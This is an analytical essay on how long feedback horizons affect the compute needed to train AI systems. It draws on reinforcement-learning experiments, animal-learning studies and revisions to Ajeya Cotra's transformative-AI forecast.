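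Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding the models only when every move was right. After the most reinforcement learning, the models' ranking by puzzle score was almost the same as their ranking by how well they had predicted human moves beforehand. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed a similar pattern in mathematics.

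Practice through reinforcement learning still needed a substantial share of the computation. For the smallest of the four models compared, the best split gave it 5% of a small compute budget but 32% of a large one. Even a 32% share adds only about half as much computation as the rest of training uses, which is tiny next to the thousandfold steps between Cotra's horizon ranges. But chess puzzles last only a few moves, so the best share for month-long tasks could be much higher.

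What the records are about also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters and tried reinforcement learning at different points during pretraining. After 4 billion of 50 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, although some runs at this stage failed to improve. It helped less on harder problems. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the pretraining data made reinforcement learning much more effective, but making the model four times larger did not.

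A small amount of relevant pretraining data may be enough for later practice to work. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems set in one kind of story, and added varying amounts of very simple problems set in another kind. The models then practised both kinds equally. When the second kind made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, practice failed to transfer the harder skills to it. At 1%, practice worked even on problems of that kind with 20 operations, though those in the pretraining data had only two.

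### New skills or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it only improves reliability, it can't take a model beyond the limits set by pretraining. The usual test is to give the original model and the one trained with reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that the original model often catches up given enough attempts, which suggests that reinforcement learning had added little new ability.

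Both patterns can appear in the same model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics. On mathematics benchmarks, it usually solved more problems on the first attempt than before training, but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On a puzzle where it had rarely succeeded, its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

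The team also used a language model to sort the answers by strategy. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 44% of the time.

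The effect seems to depend on how the model was trained beforehand and how hard its practice problems are. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning widened the range of problems their model could solve when it came straight after pretraining, and narrowed it only when they had first trained the model to imitate worked solutions. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Practising on problems with 11 to 14 operations then improved the models' results on problems with 15 to 20, which they had almost never solved before. Practice on problems that were too easy or too hard didn't reliably help.

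Qu's experiments show that a model may need only a few successes to start learning. Small language models learned two operations on strings of digits and then had to apply them in sequences of two to four steps. They carried out each operation almost perfectly but never solved a test sequence, even with 64 attempts at each of 150 problems. After reinforcement learning, two of the three models still scored zero. The third rose to 48% because it had occasionally succeeded on the practice problems. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began.

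A few worked examples could also provide those first successes. After training on 100 examples of combined operations, one of the failed models solved 6% of the test problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. With 300 examples, it solved 75% before reinforcement learning and 99% after. The tasks were tiny, but the result agrees with Motwani and colleagues' finding that skill at single steps wasn't enough for chains of mathematics problems. This suggests that a modest number of complete examples could prevent a very large number of failed attempts on long projects.

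### What the records leave out

Many records show finished work without the search that led to it. A published proof omits the approaches that failed, and a finished program rarely shows the designs its author abandoned. Training on such records gives a model many examples of good results but fewer of how people find them.

Developers can generate some of the search that records leave out. Records of chess games contain the moves but not what the players considered, so Shen and colleagues sampled possible continuations from a pretrained model and wrote them out as reasoning before the answer. Larger models trained on this reasoning solved more puzzles, especially hard ones, within 16 attempts than models trained on the answers alone. Reinforcement learning then improved the candidate moves in the models' reasoning, but the models searched more widely without searching further ahead, and they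 still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

OpenAI's labelling network inferred a different kind of missing information, the keys that the Minecraft players had pressed. This worked because only a few actions fit the video frames before and after them, but the documents before and after a business decision fit many possible reasons for it.

Complete records of projects lasting years are also hard to get. Companies write a lot of this text, but most of it is private. If a company's 50 employees each write 2,000 words a day, 250 days a year, they write 125 million words in five years. A thousand such companies would write 125 billion words, more than 1% of Ord's estimate of GPT-4's training text.

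Cloning trains a model to copy people's decisions, so it provides feedback even where long-range outcomes are scarce. But developers still need outcomes to choose whom to copy. AlphaStar learned from highly ranked players, whose ratings reflected many games. A founder may start only two or three companies in a lifetime, so it is hard to tell a good strategist from a lucky one. A model that copies all founders equally will also learn the decisions that ruined some of their companies.

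There is no record to copy for work that nobody has done. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, illustrate the difficulty by training models to produce a particular film quotation. When only the full quotation earned a reward, a model that already produced it 3.5% of the time learned it after about 40 updates without progress, but a smaller model that started at 0.5% never did. They conclude that reinforcement learning can teach a model something it almost never produces if the reward also reflects partial progress. In their experiment, that reward measured how close the text was to the known quotation. Nobody knows the right answer in advance for a new kind of company, so a reward for partial progress is much harder to define.

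### Proofs that nobody had written

Open mathematical problems are a good test of whether models can go beyond the records, because they have no solution to copy. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, October 2026) reported on an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Human experts have since worked through the proof.

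On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers. Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, but abandoned it as unreadable after more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

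One person writing 100 lines a day would need about 680 years to write that much Lean, though a person might find a far shorter proof. Williams thinks it is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Claude therefore can't have learned to produce a proof this long by copying one of similar length, and must have combined skills from much shorter work. We can't work out from the proof how many times longer this project was than Claude's training tasks, because we don't know how long those tasks were.

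The project was long, but much of the feedback was quick. A proof checker can confirm a small result long before the whole proof is finished, so errors don't have to build up over millions of lines. However, this check doesn't show whether a correct result will help prove the main theorem. Choosing a promising route still takes long-range judgement, and Claude had help with that. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

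The mathematics results are therefore strong evidence that a model can combine skills from short problems to do very long work when a computer can check the parts. They are weaker evidence that a model can learn to choose a long-term strategy from short problems alone. The controlled experiments found much less carry-over to longer problems, such as from 14 operations to 20, but they used far smaller models that had no checker to catch mistakes along the way.

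Mathematics also suits pretraining unusually well. Much of its literature is public and explains its methods step by step, so a model can learn a technique from many worked examples before combining it with others in a new way.

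## How people learn tasks that take months or years

People manage projects that last years without first completing thousands of them, and they usually need far less practice than machines do. Cotra notes that professional StarCraft and Dota players train for a few years, and puts the practice behind OpenAI Five at 7,000 subjective years and behind AlphaStar at 400,000. Someone who plays eight hours a day for three years plays for one year in total, so the gap for Dota is about 7,000 to one. (The AlphaStar figure may cover many agents, since the system's stated speed implies only 1,000 to 2,200 years for each.)

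*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* gives a smaller gap. Hilton and colleagues estimate that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to play one-against-one Dota as well as an extremely large network would after 5 billion interactions, which means the network would need 100 to 1,000 times as much experience. The factor is about 10,000 on the simpler game StarPilot, but there the network spends much of its training learning to recognise what is on the screen, which a person can already do. They call the Dota estimate crude and expect pretraining to narrow the gap. EfficientZero had already closed it on short Atari games.

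These comparisons don't isolate the effect of delay, because the person and the machine play games of the same length. Long projects are more informative. Someone who spends a 40-year career on one-year projects finishes 40 of them. If each either succeeded or failed, the results would carry at most 40 bits of information. Three tokens of text can carry 48, using Toby Ord's figure of 16 bits per token. People must therefore learn most of what they know about such work from something other than its final results.

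### Early signals in the brain

Some early feedback comes from dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release when events turn out better than expected. On the standard account, dopamine signals the temporal-difference (TD) error. Once an animal has learned that a tone precedes a drink of sugar water, its dopamine neurons respond to the tone, so the brain gets a learning signal before the reward arrives.

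The textbook version of TD learning has one discount factor, which mixes up the size of a reward with its delay. A small reward soon and a large one later can have the same value. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, show that a learner with several discount factors can separate the two. Suppose it values a reward of size R, t steps away, with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9:

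ratio of the two values = (R × 0.99ᵗ) / (R × 0.9ᵗ) = 1.1ᵗ

The reward's size, R, cancels, so a ratio of 2.6 means that the reward is ten steps away. The learner can then be far-sighted or short-sighted as the situation requires. In a simulated maze that required both, an agent with two discount factors made the best choice 94% of the time, compared with 83% for an agent with one.

Masset and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in mice and found that different neurons discounted future rewards at different rates. A neuron's rate in one task correlated with its rate in another, which suggests that the rate is a stable property of the cell. These were brief laboratory tasks, so they don't show that any neuron responds to results months away.

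If the brain passed credit for a result back one moment at a time, learning to do a year-long project would take an enormous number of repetitions. People may avoid this by keeping the same idea in mind throughout. Someone restoring a boat thinks about the finished boat while buying timber and again on the day it floats, so the brain could link the two days directly. This explanation is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it.

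### Looking back from a reward

A brain can also bridge a delay by keeping a trace of recent activity for a later reward to act on. Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen (2015), in *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, found that dopamine arriving after the activity can strengthen connections between brain cells that would otherwise have weakened. *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* (2019) points out that a learner with such a trace can learn a long sequence of actions from a single success, which the simplest TD method can't do.

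Other researchers think animals start from the reward and work out what usually comes before it. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water about a second after a brief tone, keeping that delay fixed and varying the time between trials. The last column is the product of the other two.

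| Time between trials | Trials needed to learn | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

With gaps of up to ten minutes between trials, the total time mice needed to learn hardly changed, so a mouse that had ten times as many trials in an hour and a half learned no sooner. Mice that had only six trials a day, one minute apart, needed about as many trials to learn as mice that had 50, so longer rest between sessions doesn't explain why mice learned more per trial when trials were further apart. The pattern didn't hold with an hour between trials, when a constant total time would have meant learning after 1.3 trials.

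Burke and colleagues explain the pattern with a model that updates its main estimate only when a reward arrives, by checking whether the tone came first. A reward after ten minutes gets ten times the weight of a reward after one minute because it covers ten times as much experience. The temporal-difference (TD) models they tested fitted the data less well and needed more total time to learn when the trials were further apart. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) adds support with its finding that animals unlearned the link between a signal and an outcome only when they got the outcome without the signal that used to precede it.

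Some mice waited much longer between attempts than others, but the feedback horizon was about a second for all of them. The table is therefore a reason to doubt that more attempts always lead to more learning, but it doesn't show that late feedback is harmless.

### Stretching every interval together

Other conditioning experiments did vary the delay. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers trained pigeons to expect food after a light came on. The number of trials the birds needed to learn this depended on the average time between feedings divided by the time from the start of the light to the food. Doubling this ratio roughly halved the number of trials. A pigeon that gets a 10-second light and food every minute should therefore need as many trials as one that gets a 60-second light and food every six minutes.

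Later results from rats and mice were mixed, and some experiments found that the length of the signal mattered even when the ratio stayed the same. *Information, certainty, and learning* (Harris and Gallistel, 2026) tested 14 groups of rats with ratios from 1.5 to 300. The ratio predicted how many trials the rats needed, and neither C nor T had a detectable effect beyond it. Groups with the highest ratios learned more slowly than the pigeon results predicted. Harris and Gallistel suspect this is partly because the rats had no earlier practice at finding the food. In a separate test, untrained rats typically took 39 seconds to reach their first pellet, which would have made a short signal much less informative.

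The ratio rule also fits Burke's main results up to ten minutes, because T was fixed there and only C changed. The two accounts make different predictions when every interval is stretched tenfold. If only the time between rewards mattered, learning would take a tenth as many trials, whereas the ratio rule predicts no change.

The pigeon with the 60-second light still needs six times as many minutes as the other pigeon, which matches the assumption in Cotra's formula. Interval scaling is therefore no reason to remove the multiplier, but it does suggest that delay alone doesn't necessarily increase the number of attempts needed.

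Information theory may explain the ratio rule. Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, describes an animal that spends six hours in a chamber, hears a noise and gets a shock one second later. The noise cuts the expected wait for a shock from 21,600 seconds to one, a gain of 14.4 bits of information, so a single experience could be enough to learn from. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, found a similar pattern with tones during which food never came. Making the periods between tones four times as long gave rats more food but slowed their learning, because the end of a tone was then less informative about when the next pellet would come.

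### From minutes to years

Gallistel and Shahan (2024) report in *Time-scale invariant contingency yields one-shot reinforcement learning despite extremely long delays* that rats can learn from a single delayed reward. Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025) write in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* that this work extended the evidence for interval scaling from about one minute to at least 16 minutes. A year is about 33,000 times as long as that. *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens* (2022) found evidence of limits at much shorter delays, as animals linked a signal with a reward only within a certain window of time.

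Real work also has many more possible causes than a quiet chamber. A manager who makes 20 decisions a day makes 5,000 in a working year, and any of them might explain the annual result. Timing helps little in choosing among them. If a company sets its strategy every January and sees the result every December, T is almost as long as C, so the ratio is close to 1, where the rule predicts no learning from timing. The manager has to learn instead from how good the results are and from knowing how the business works.

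Some human experiments suggest that this kind of knowledge matters more than the length of the delay. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) describes a motor-skill task in which people who got their reward after one second kept improving, while those who waited six seconds improved quickly at first, then levelled off and finished worse. It also reports that delay harms people's judgements of cause and effect less when they know how long a result should take. A gardener who knows that bulbs planted in October flower in spring won't attribute the flowers to whatever happened in March. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* (2025) notes that an earlier experiment by Willett and Rottman found no difference between learning causes over a long period and a short one. But participants in such studies are told which possible causes to consider, and identifying those causes is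 much of the difficulty in a long project.

Engineers can build some of this flexibility into a machine. Kabir and colleagues gave an agent a memory whose units are tuned to different delays, each a fixed multiple of the one before. Doubling every interval then shifts the pattern of activity along the row of units but keeps its shape, so a network can still recognise it. On simple timing tasks, the agent learned across a much wider range of timescales than agents with standard memory networks, though it still had to wait for the result.

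### Teachers, practice and a sense of progress

People get much of their early feedback from other people. A supervisor who tells a doctoral student in the second month that an experiment has no control group is drawing on what happened to earlier students, so the student learns from projects that took years without repeating them. As in Cotra's tooth-brushing example, this works only for what somebody has already learned.

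*Deliberate practice* means working on a specific weakness, with quick feedback and repeated attempts to correct it. A violinist can play a difficult ten-second passage up to 360 times in an hour, but a 30-minute concerto only twice. The violinist can hear a wrong note immediately, and a teacher can point out errors the violinist can't yet hear. Practising parts isn't always enough, as Motwani and colleagues found with chains of mathematics problems. Musicians also rehearse whole pieces.

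An explicit plan gives a long project checkpoints it would otherwise lack. Someone writing a history book might plan to finish the archive work by June and draft two chapters by September. If they miss the June date, they have evidence long before the publisher's deadline that the book will be late. But meeting the dates can give false reassurance, because they measure how much of the work is done, not how good it is. The author may meet every date and still produce a book that nobody wants to read.

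Experienced people also check their own work and develop a sense of whether it is going well. This sense acts as a value function, and people need to see results to learn it. A newspaper editor sees how readers respond to thousands of articles, while a founder sees the outcome of very few companies. We should therefore expect the editor's instincts to be more reliable, even if both feel equally sure. People checking their own work are also limited to what they already know, so they can find a gap in an argument but can't find out whether customers will pay for a product.

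The direct evidence that early feedback helps is weak for tasks that take months or years. The motor-skill experiment compared delays of one and six seconds. To measure how much early feedback helps with year-long work, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to different kinds of feedback and follow them for years. Comparing experts with beginners is easier but less informative, because people who improve quickly may also choose to practise more.

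### What people inherit

A 30-year-old has had time for only a few year-long projects, yet can often do a new one reasonably well. One interpretation is that people learn almost everything they need for such projects from quick feedback, and a few long attempts are enough to learn the rest.

The other reading is that evolution had already done the long training. People are born with drives that reward them within seconds for things that affected their ancestors' survival over years, such as eating, exploring and winning the approval of others. In reward-shaping terms, a child starts life with good intermediate rewards, but natural selection had to find them through the outcomes of whole lifetimes. Evolution may also have shaped the rules by which people learn. Rats readily avoid a new taste that came hours before an illness, but they are much slower to learn to avoid a light or a sound. This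 inherited bias lets them learn across a long delay by ruling out most possible causes in advance.

Evolution can have supplied only a limited amount in this way. The genome holds 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, while the brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections. That is less than one bit for every 16,000 connections, so genes can't specify most of what an adult knows. They can specify drives, a general layout and rules for learning. Evolution may have needed an enormous number of lifetimes to find these, even if they take little space to store.

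The two readings are compatible, because one concerns how much training a capable learner needs for a task and the other concerns how much it took to produce that learner. No one's ancestors were selected for their ability to run a software company, so whatever people inherit must be general enough to carry over to new kinds of work. If long training was necessary, it was needed to produce the learner rather than to teach each job separately.

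Human experiments can't show whether learning long tasks requires what people inherited from evolution, because every participant has that inheritance. An AI could provide a better test. If a model trained only on short tasks and human records learned an unfamiliar year-long job as quickly as a person does, its developers would have produced a capable learner without repeating evolution's long episodes. But the records would still have come from people who had inherited the results of those episodes, so the test would show that a machine can gain the benefits of the inheritance through human records, not that the inheritance was unnecessary.

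## What compute-based forecasts should assume

Forecasters have to choose a value of H now, without waiting for that test, and the choice depends mostly on how many of a model's training examples have to be long.

### The share of long examples

Cotra gives a simple way to combine short and long examples. If a model needs N examples that last one step and M that last 10,000 steps, the effective horizon is their average length:

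H = (N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

H is about 2 steps if one example in 10,000 is long, and about 101 steps if one in 100 is. Long examples account for most of the compute once their share exceeds one divided by their length, which here is one in 10,000.

Most jobs mix more than two timescales. In Cotra's decay model, which has ten, a fraction q of the remaining data goes to each timescale in turn, and the longest gets whatever is left:

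- Share of data lasting 10ᵏ seconds, for k from 0 to 8: q(1 − q)ᵏ
- Share lasting a billion seconds: (1 − q)⁹

Cotra calculated H for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8, and the same formula gives the other rows below. The last two columns convert H into a delay in the forecast date relative to the top row, assuming that *effective compute* (the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) grows by a constant factor each year. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's forecast implied growth of 3.6 times a year, and Epoch AI's later data gives 10.7.

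| q | Effective horizon | Delay at 3.6 times a year | Delay at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 seconds | – | – |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes | 3.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 0.7 | 7.4 hours | 6.2 years | 3.4 years |
| 0.5 | 25 days | 9.7 years | 5.2 years |
| 0.2 | 4.4 years | 12.9 years | 7.0 years |

At q = 0.9, each timescale has a tenth as many examples as the one before, but each example lasts ten times as long, so all ten timescales use roughly the same amount of compute. At lower values of q, the longest examples use most of the compute. Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.8 makes H a hundred times longer, and nobody has measured q for any job. The forecast dates are much less sensitive to q than H is, especially when effective compute grows quickly.

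The model also assumes that the same fraction applies at every timescale. But a single value of q can't describe a profession that needs very few day-long examples and many year-long ones, which might be the case if learning over months is a skill that shorter practice doesn't teach.

### Why the 2020 forecast came out late

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in 2026 that Cotra's forecast came out about twenty years late mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. The growth figures support this. Her forecast had total growth of 3.6 times a year, with efficiency improving 1.3 times a year, which leaves about 2.8 times for computation itself. In the later data, efficiency improves 3.0 times a year and computation grows 3.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in her total.

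Choosing the wrong end of the horizon range could have shifted Cotra's forecast slightly more than her wrong growth rate did. The gap between her short-horizon and long-horizon medians, 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP, takes 12.6 years to cross at her growth rate. Alexander puts the total increase needed at about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at her rate and 12 at the later one, so the wrong rate added about ten years. Alexander thinks the choice of horizon hardly mattered, because the range he considers most plausible, hours to days, sits near the middle of Cotra's estimates, and removing the others barely changes the forecast. But this shows only that her errors about the horizon could cancel in the average.

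He further argues that METR's results rule out an H of seconds, because AIs already finish tasks that take people hours. But how long a task takes people is different from how long a feedback horizon a model needs in training. If an agent trained mostly on one-second feedback could finish day-long tasks, that would be evidence for a short H.

### How Cotra changed her mind

In 2020, Cotra guessed that shortcuts such as human feedback could plausibly bring the horizon, H, down to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040. Her model kept the probabilities of different horizons fixed, but she noted that a more accurate model would make short horizons more likely over time.

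By 2022, Cotra had moved towards short horizons, but for a different reason. She had earlier pictured the first transformative model as one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including science. Now she thought it would be enough for the model to automate most of the work in machine learning. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, and AI systems doing that work made the field ten times faster, building one would take a year. She had still seen little evidence that training a model to learn new skills efficiently took less compute than she had thought.

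Cotra expected AI research to need less long-horizon training than other sciences, because a lot of code is available and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, whereas a biology paper omits much of the thinking behind the experiment. She therefore gave substantial weight to a new possibility, that training would take about as much computation as scaling a language model to roughly brain size. In that case, the horizon H is close to one second, and reinforcement learning needs many orders of magnitude less data than pretraining. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and her median moved to 2040. Several other changes contributed, including a correction that lowered her estimate of the price of computation in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

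In this version, the most important H is the horizon of AI research, which may be much shorter than that of running a company. The argument is weaker if choosing a good research direction takes months of feedback. AI research also needs computation for experiments, which automating the researchers doesn't provide.

### Where later models put the horizon

Later forecasting models mostly don't treat the horizon, H, as a separate input. Tom Davidson's 2023 model extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. It starts from the total computation needed for full automation, so the horizon affects the forecast only through that total. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox reran the model with Epoch AI's growth figures and got 2030.

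Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links AI development to economic growth. It maps the computation used to train and run AI systems to the share of work tasks they can do, and users can change how much computation full automation requires. In this model, a task whose results take years to appear is one of the last that more computation automates. This simplification hides the possibility that a new source of early feedback could let one kind of work be automated with far less computation without affecting the rest. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and oversimplifies tasks. An optional extension lets investors in the model start out unsure how much computation automation needs and learn from results, which is a reasonable way to represent uncertainty about H.

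The AI Futures Project uses task length instead. Its forecasters estimate how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can greatly accelerate AI research. Alexander gives their guess as a few weeks to a few months. Anyone can check progress towards this threshold, which is a big advantage over H. But the trend in task length already includes the effects of bigger models, better data and earlier feedback. If the trend so far depended on tasks that computers can check quickly, it may not continue for work that they can't.

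### Counting a saving once

A technique that gives earlier feedback can enter a forecast in two places. Suppose a good value function lets a model learn from a minute of work what used to take an hour. The forecaster can divide the horizon length, H, by 60 or count the saving as algorithmic progress. Doing both cuts the estimated training compute by a factor of 3,600 instead of 60.

Forecasters can easily count shorter feedback horizons twice, because broad measures of progress may already include them. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* groups improvements in algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. For example, a forecaster might expect the feedback horizon H to fall from 8.8 hours to 32 seconds over ten years, or by about a factor of 2 a year. If total progress is 3.0 times a year and includes that fall, everything else contributes only 1.5 times a year. Using both the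 falling H and the full 3.0 would underestimate the compute needed for training by a factor of about 1,000 by the end of the ten years.

Cotra's forecast may double-count some techniques for shortening a long task's horizon. Her short-horizon range partly reflects the chance that engineers find such techniques, and her separate allowance for algorithmic progress could include them too. She assumed progress of only 30% a year, so the double counting was probably small, but it could be much larger for someone who keeps her probabilities and raises progress to 200%.

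Whether a measured rate of progress already includes gains from earlier feedback depends on what researchers measured. Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so a better value function for later practice wouldn't change it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The evaluation settings varied, and earlier feedback is only one possible reason for such gains. Still, a forecaster who takes the rate of progress from pretraining loss can reasonably enter a shorter H as well, but one who takes it from the computation needed to reach a given level of ability should not, because that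 rate may already include earlier feedback.

The size of a saving can also depend on the scale at which researchers measure it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency 1.1 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times at 10²⁵. The saving from earlier feedback may similarly depend on task length. In Cheikhi and Russo's simulation, the advantage of TD learning grew with the number of steps, so a saving measured on short mathematics problems could underestimate the saving on a month-long project.

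### Models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

Forecasters can check their compute assumptions against a figure from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. According to a discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this includes reinforcement learning. In a note published by Willison (2025), Anthropic had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also below 10²⁶ FLOP, but that it expected later models to be much bigger.

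Cotra's short-range median is 100,000 times as much as 10²⁶ FLOP, but it assumes the methods of 2020. If efficiency tripled every year for six years, 10²⁶ FLOP now achieves what 7 × 10²⁸ would have achieved then, which is still 140 times less than the median. To close the gap, efficiency would have had to improve by a factor of 6.8 every year.

A shorter horizon can't close the gap either, because Cotra's total for a one-second horizon, about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, is still more than 80 times the adjusted figure. If a model of this size proved transformative, progress must have been faster than a factor of 3.0 a year, or Cotra's estimates of the necessary model size or data must be too high.

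These models don't meet Cotra's 2020 standard, since the world economy isn't doubling every few years. They come closer to the one she adopted in 2022. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that have begun to automate more of their own development, but this doesn't show that they have made it many times faster. Kaplan's figure is therefore equally compatible with the short range and with the longer ones, which predict an even bigger shortfall.

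"Most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, suggests that the largest models used more compute, and considers a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0, which would reduce the gap to a factor of about 45.

Some of Nesov's other guesses can be used to roughly estimate H for a current model. He thinks a recent Claude Opus model may use about 450 billion parameters for each token and have trained on 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens in all. At four tokens a second, that is about 7 trillion subjective seconds. By Cotra's formula, a network of that size needs 3.6 trillion data points, so H is about two seconds per data point.

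The estimate is probably too low. The same calculation for GPT-3 gives about 0.04 seconds, less time than it takes to read a word, which suggests that the formula overstates how much data is needed. But even 20 times the Claude estimate is under a minute. Kaplan's total includes reinforcement learning, so if Nesov's guesses are about right, practice on long tasks can't have raised the average by much. The estimate describes the training of existing models, and a model that can learn a new profession may need different training.

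### What each assumption predicts

Suppose the best training runs at the end of 2026 are equivalent to 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms, and effective compute keeps growing 10.7 times a year. Runs would then reach Cotra's median for short horizons in early 2029, for medium horizons in mid-2032 and for long horizons in late 2035. The last date requires nearly 90,000 times as much actual computation as now, so it could easily come later if spending slows. Most Claude models haven't grown at anything like that rate.

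A short horizon is the best assumption for work that people have recorded in detail and computers can check quickly. Models already do long software tasks, even though their training seems to average only seconds per data point. If the assumption is right, better pretraining should keep improving performance on longer projects, and training on episodes that last days should take only a small share of computation. The assumption would be doubtful if developers had to spend most of their computation on such episodes and still saw slow improvement.

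For the economy as a whole, a mixture of horizons that averages minutes to hours is easier to defend. Motwani and colleagues' chains of mathematics problems suggest that some practice on longer tasks is necessary, but a modest amount can help. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* found that a longer horizon mainly multiplied the training needed, without clearly changing how it grows with model size. A forecaster can therefore include a moderate horizon, H, without redoing the rest of the calculation. On this view, the share of computation spent on long episodes should rise as developers attempt longer jobs, and AI should improve first where results arrive within hours.

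Alexander argues against going much higher. Employees of AI companies may stay less than a year on average, yet their projects continue, so a series of short-term workers can do valuable work. This is a good argument against the idea that one worker must see a whole project through, but it is less convincing about training, because those employees arrived with years of experience.

Learning itself is still the best candidate for a skill that requires long-horizon training. In 2022, Cotra didn't accept EfficientZero's two hours of Atari practice as evidence that machines had caught up with people at learning, because the system spent much of that time discovering basic facts, such as that touching an enemy is fatal. She thought a person would pick these up in 15 to 60 seconds. She said she would be more impressed by a model that had trained on many video games and could then play an unfamiliar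 one decently after a few hours, or by one that learned language well from only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. If long horizons are necessary, models should keep improving at familiar work but remain poor at learning a new job over several months until developers train them on episodes of about that length.

Even then, the delay could be shorter than the seven years between the short and long dates. If AI research itself needs only quick feedback, automated researchers could speed up progress for much of that time.
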